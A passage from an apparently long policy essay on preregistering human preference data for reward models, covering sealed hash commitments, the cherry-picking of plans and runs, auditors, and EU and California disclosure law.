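Some of the drawbacks apply to any registry of failures. Readers learn almost nothing from a failed project unless they trust the people who ran it, so somebody competent would have to review the entries, and those reviewers might have better uses for their time. Other drawbacks are specific to safety research. Much of it is private, some results could be dangerous to publish, and a registered project that never produced a paper might itself reveal something sensitive. Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and encouragement from well-known researchers.

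The post sketched an idea and did not announce a working registry. Researchers do not need a special registry to timestamp a plan, since Gringras used the Open Science Framework, as did Xu and Chen. But researchers would still lack a journal committed in advance to publishing the result, which was the other half of Scher's proposal.

This field now has a journal, the Alignment Journal, with a board of eight senior editors. It began by inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors say they want more negative results, such as impossibility proofs, refutations of published findings and failed attempts to formalise an idea.

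It would be a poor fit for a preregistered preference dataset, however. The editors decline "benchmark and dataset papers" without sending them to reviewers, and want claims that would still matter if any particular dataset disappeared. Their published scope and acceptance criteria do not mention registered reports. A developer might have a better chance with a paper that makes a theoretical claim about how to combine ratings and uses the dataset only to test it.

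The journal could add advance review more easily than most journals. In an earlier post, *An alignment journal features and policies*, its founders proposed paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, partly to make them thorough and prompt. Reviewing a plan as well as the finished paper takes more work, and payment would partly address Scher's worry about reviewers' time. The founders also want a reviewer to write a public summary of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses. The reviewer could also say there whether the researchers had followed their plan.

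### Has anyone registered a preference dataset?

Preregistration has become more common in research on language models. Xu and Chen cite nine other papers from 2026 with preregistered or frozen designs. But no developer in the studies described here registered the target, rater pool and aggregation rule of a preference dataset before collecting the ratings. A developer could still have done so without publicising the registration, or kept it private.

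Each of the nearest examples covers part of the work. Jha wrote a plan for analysing preference data that other people had already collected. Gringras preregistered rules for scoring chatbot answers, but mostly used AI scorers and did not set out to train a reward model. Yin trained a model on AI judgments, with a self-dated plan and a later main test. The study of depression ratings used a registered plan and new ratings from language models, but those ratings describe patients rather than which of two answers is better.

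Preregistration suits human preference data better than it suits most of these experiments, so the obstacle is probably that the organisations paying for the ratings have little reason to publish their plans.

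## Whether commercial developers could register their plans

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the preference data they use to train their chatbots private. A public registration would show rivals what the data are for and how the company plans to collect them. But a company could commit to a plan and keep it secret until later. How useful this would be depends on what outsiders can already find out and who could check the plan.

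### What companies disclose about their raters

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of information, giving a point for each item a company disclosed adequately. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop may reflect a harder test, because more than half the items were new and several others were stricter than before.

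Twelve items concern how a company acquires its data. IBM earned all twelve points, Google four, Anthropic three, OpenAI one and xAI none. OpenAI earned its point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. Three of the twelve items cover data that people create or label for the model: who supplied the data, what instructions the company gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, lists all three as "Not disclosed". The o3 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's testing and safety, mentions only information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

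None of the 100 items mentions how a company combines its ratings. The items on data processing might cover this, but the sample answer describes cleaning up web text. A company could probably earn every point without revealing its aggregation rule.

The index covers models that were current in May 2025. OpenAI has since published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), using a form that EU law requires. Two sentences in the summary describe data that the company and its vendors created "to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", for example by hiring experienced professionals to produce examples of office work. The summary does not mention comparisons between answers, raters' instructions or a reward model.

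Companies publish constitutions and specifications for their models' behaviour. But Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how these documents shape data collection, so they cannot check whether a model behaves as its raters' instructions intended. If a chatbot flatters its users, the raters may have followed instructions that favoured flattery or ignored instructions that forbade it. Each case would need a different remedy, and only the company can tell which case it is.

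Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to close this gap. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinationals, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Companies that let anyone download their models are not much more open about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training data description that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

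### Sealing a plan

A developer can prove that it wrote a plan by a certain date without revealing the plan. It would work like this:

1. The developer writes the full plan, including the target, rater pool, aggregation rule and exact question, and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters.
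3. It sends the fingerprint to an independent registry, which dates and publishes it. The developer keeps the plan and the random string secret.
4. It collects the ratings and trains the reward model.
5. When it makes a public claim about the result, it publishes the plan and the random string. Anyone can run the file through the same formula and compare the fingerprints.

Changing one comma in the plan would produce a completely different fingerprint. Nobody has publicly shown two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so the developer can't substitute a different plan later.

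The random string stops rivals from guessing the plan. Without it, if the registry used a standard form with only twenty plausible combinations of answers, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of each combination and see which one matches. If the developer adds a random string of 128 bits, the rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings for each combination.

A developer could also seal each answer separately with its own random string. It could then reveal the target and the aggregation rule but keep the name of its rating firm secret. Readers would see which answers remained sealed and could ask why.

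Once the developer opened the plan, outsiders could read the raters' instructions and test the chatbot against them, which would close much of the gap that Lambert describes. But without seeing the ratings, they could not check whether the raters had followed the instructions or whether the developer had dropped some raters.

### A hundred sealed plans

A developer can cheat by sealing many plans and opening only one. Suppose that, before its survey of British adults, the developer seals one plan that names the public's preferences as the target and another that names company policy. Both plans include the question "Which answer is better?", which is vague enough to suit either target. If the reward model predicts public opinion badly but fits the policy well, the developer opens only the second plan. Its date makes company policy look like the target all along, when the developer actually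 settled on it after seeing the results.

A developer that registered many plans could almost always point to one that fit its results. If each of 100 independent plans had a 5 per cent chance of fitting the results by luck, at least one would fit about 99.4 per cent of the time.

The registry therefore has to count the plans as well as date them. It would need to verify who is filing, assign every plan to a numbered project and publish the total for each project. It could also set a deadline for the developer to open every plan for the project, and list any that stay sealed as unreported. If a company opened only plan 37 of 100, readers could then see that the plan was weak evidence of what the company had intended.

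Honest developers would also file several plans, because they revise their instructions between rounds. To distinguish revisions from hedging, the registry could require each new plan to include the fingerprint of the one it replaces. An honest project's plans would then form a single chain, while a hedging developer would have several parallel chains.

The developer could still pretend that two chains belonged to different projects, or file one through a subsidiary. The firm supplying the raters could make this harder by refusing to start work without a fingerprint and confirming to the registry which contract the fingerprint belonged to. This would be a modest safeguard because the firm depends on the developer for business, but it would add a witness to when collection began.

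### Recording every run

Even a developer with only one plan can train the reward model many times and report the best run. Keita and Homan (2026) address this part of the problem in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. They point out that preregistration commits researchers to a plan but does not show that the reported numbers came from carrying it out. They call a result nonrepudiable if a record ties it to a computation that took place and the author cannot later alter or deny that record.

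The tool K-Veritas runs alongside an experiment and records fingerprints of the code and the output, along with the computer's activity. It reduces everything to one 64-character fingerprint, which an outside service signs with a key that the researcher never holds. The service never receives the data, which would matter to a company. It also logs each run as it ends, including failures, so the final record shows how many runs took place and how many the researcher kept.

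A similar count would expose much of the selection among twenty pipelines. But Keita and Homan acknowledge that the tool misses anything a researcher runs outside it, and that someone who controls the operating system can feed it false information. Their published example record is for a model with 15 million parameters, trained on one machine in under two and a half hours. Commercial training runs are far larger and spread over many machines.

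The tool can show that a reward model achieved a certain score on a certain file of preference ratings, but it cannot show who gave the ratings, what question they answered or whether the developer deleted a disappointing batch beforehand. When a language model gives the ratings, the tool could record that computation too. Registration by itself proves least in that case, so the two methods complement each other well.

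Keita and Homan propose a minimal version for companies that covers only final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. This would protect trade secrets, but a developer should also have to report the number of runs. They aim the proposal at conferences and estimate that a requirement would take three to eight years. They built the tool they recommend, although they say any system with the same properties would work.

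### An embargo or an auditor

A developer could instead give the plan itself to someone else. The Open Science Framework lets researchers embargo a registration for up to four years, after which it becomes public. A company could also file the plan confidentially with an auditor, who would later compare it with the work and publish a verdict.

| | Sealed fingerprint | Embargoed registry | Confidential auditor |
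|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the plan at first | The developer | The developer and the registry | The developer and the auditor |
| Who makes it public | The developer, if it chooses | The registry, on a set date | Possibly nobody |
| Who could reject a vague plan | Nobody | The registry, if it reviews plans | The auditor |
| Who could compare it with private ratings | The developer | The developer | The auditor |
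| Main weakness | The developer may never open it | The plan may leak | The developer pays the auditor |

Under an embargo, a developer cannot hide a failure by staying silent, because the registry holds the plan and can publish it on schedule. A registry that holds only a fingerprint cannot recover the plan from it. However, some companies would refuse to trust an outside website with their rating instructions, and a leak before a product launch could do real harm.

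Of these options, only an auditor can fully verify private data. The auditor can read the instructions, inspect the raw ratings, ask the rating firm about abandoned batches and check the aggregation. The public would have to trust the auditor's verdict. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator or a group of customers should appoint the auditor instead.

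The two methods work best together. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the plan and gives the auditor the plan itself, the auditor can't quietly accept a different plan later, because its fingerprint would not match the published one.

### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act reads almost like a requirement to declare a target. It requires suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data, covering the design choices, how the developer collected and labeled the data, and the developer's assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Preference data used to adjust a model's parameters would seem to count as training data. The article also includes "aggregation" as a step in preparing data, but it is unclear whether this covers combining several people's ratings.

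However, Article 10 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because many people use it. The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 10 does not require developers to write down their assumptions before collecting data. The Commission's 2021 draft called for a "prior assessment" of whether suitable data were available, but the final text drops the word "prior". A separate article requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, but by then the developer will have seen the system's results.

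Annex XI is more relevant because it applies to general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. Developers must document their key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also describe how they obtained and selected their data. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, they must also describe alignment and fine-tuning.

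A full answer would probably have to explain what the reward model is meant to reward. But the annex does not mention raters, their instructions or how the developer combines ratings, so a brief answer about "human feedback" might be enough. Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request and do not have to publish it.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Penalties have been possible since August 2026. Again, no part of the document has to exist before data collection begins, so a developer could write all of it shortly before release, after seeing the results.

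The accompanying code of practice helps a little, because companies that sign it agree to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years. The AI Office could therefore check whether a stated purpose had changed. Wan and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that have signed in full, while Meta has not signed. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation but does not require them to.

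A summary of training content is the only thing every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. Wan and colleagues expected this requirement to make companies more open about training data. It has produced some new information, but the two sentences in the GPT-5.2 summary suggest it will reveal little about raters.

### What California law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and publish certain facts about each new model. The Act does not require them to describe their training data or their raters. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

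AB 2013, a less well-known California law also in force since January 2026, comes closer. It applies to developers of any size whose generative AI is offered to Californians. They must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including "how the datasets further the intended purpose" of the system, what types of labels the data contain, and whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it appears to cover preference data.

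This law makes developers publicly declare a purpose, which is more than Annex XI requires. But a developer can wait until just before release to post the summary, and the law does not require it to include raters' instructions or an aggregation rule. A company that changed its target after seeing the results could comply by describing only the new target.

### Costs, rivals and vague plans

Sealing a plan costs almost nothing, and writing one should take little extra work, because the developer already has to write instructions and a contract for its rating firm. Logging weekly changes would take more effort. Hiring an auditor to inspect the raw ratings would be the largest expense, and a big company could afford it more easily than a small one. A regulator could reasonably begin with the most widely used models.

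Competitive harm is a stronger objection to publishing a plan than to sealing one. Rating instructions can reveal what a company intends to improve next, and a list of specialist raters can reveal which market it hopes to enter. Most of this information loses its value once the product is out. Even if plans were sealed, a sudden run of filings would suggest that a company was preparing a new model. The registry could reduce this risk by publishing filing counts only a few times a year.

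Some companies may also gain from openness. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances because they take on some of a model's risk. A hospital buying a chatbot could ask for proof that its supplier had set the target and chosen the experts before collecting ratings. A supplier with a sealed plan could provide that proof without revealing the plan to its rivals.

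Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue for compulsory preregistration in AI research, partly to give policymakers better evidence. They note that publishers and reviewers would have to agree, but a company that never submits papers would still need pressure from customers or the law to preregister.

A legal requirement would make vague plans more tempting, because a company that risks a fine for departing from its plan will ask its lawyers to word it so vaguely that nothing would count as a departure. Sealing the plan makes this worse, since nobody can object to the wording until the ratings have been collected.

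The GPT-5.2 summary shows that the design of a form affects what a company discloses. OpenAI ticked a box when the form offered ranges, such as more than 10 trillion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of text, but listed only kinds of site, such as academic repositories and government resources, when asked for the most relevant website domains. A registry for preference data should therefore ask closed questions where possible: whether the raters apply the company's policy or give their own opinion, how many people rate each pair, and what happens to a split vote. It should also penalise developers only for changes they fail to disclose.
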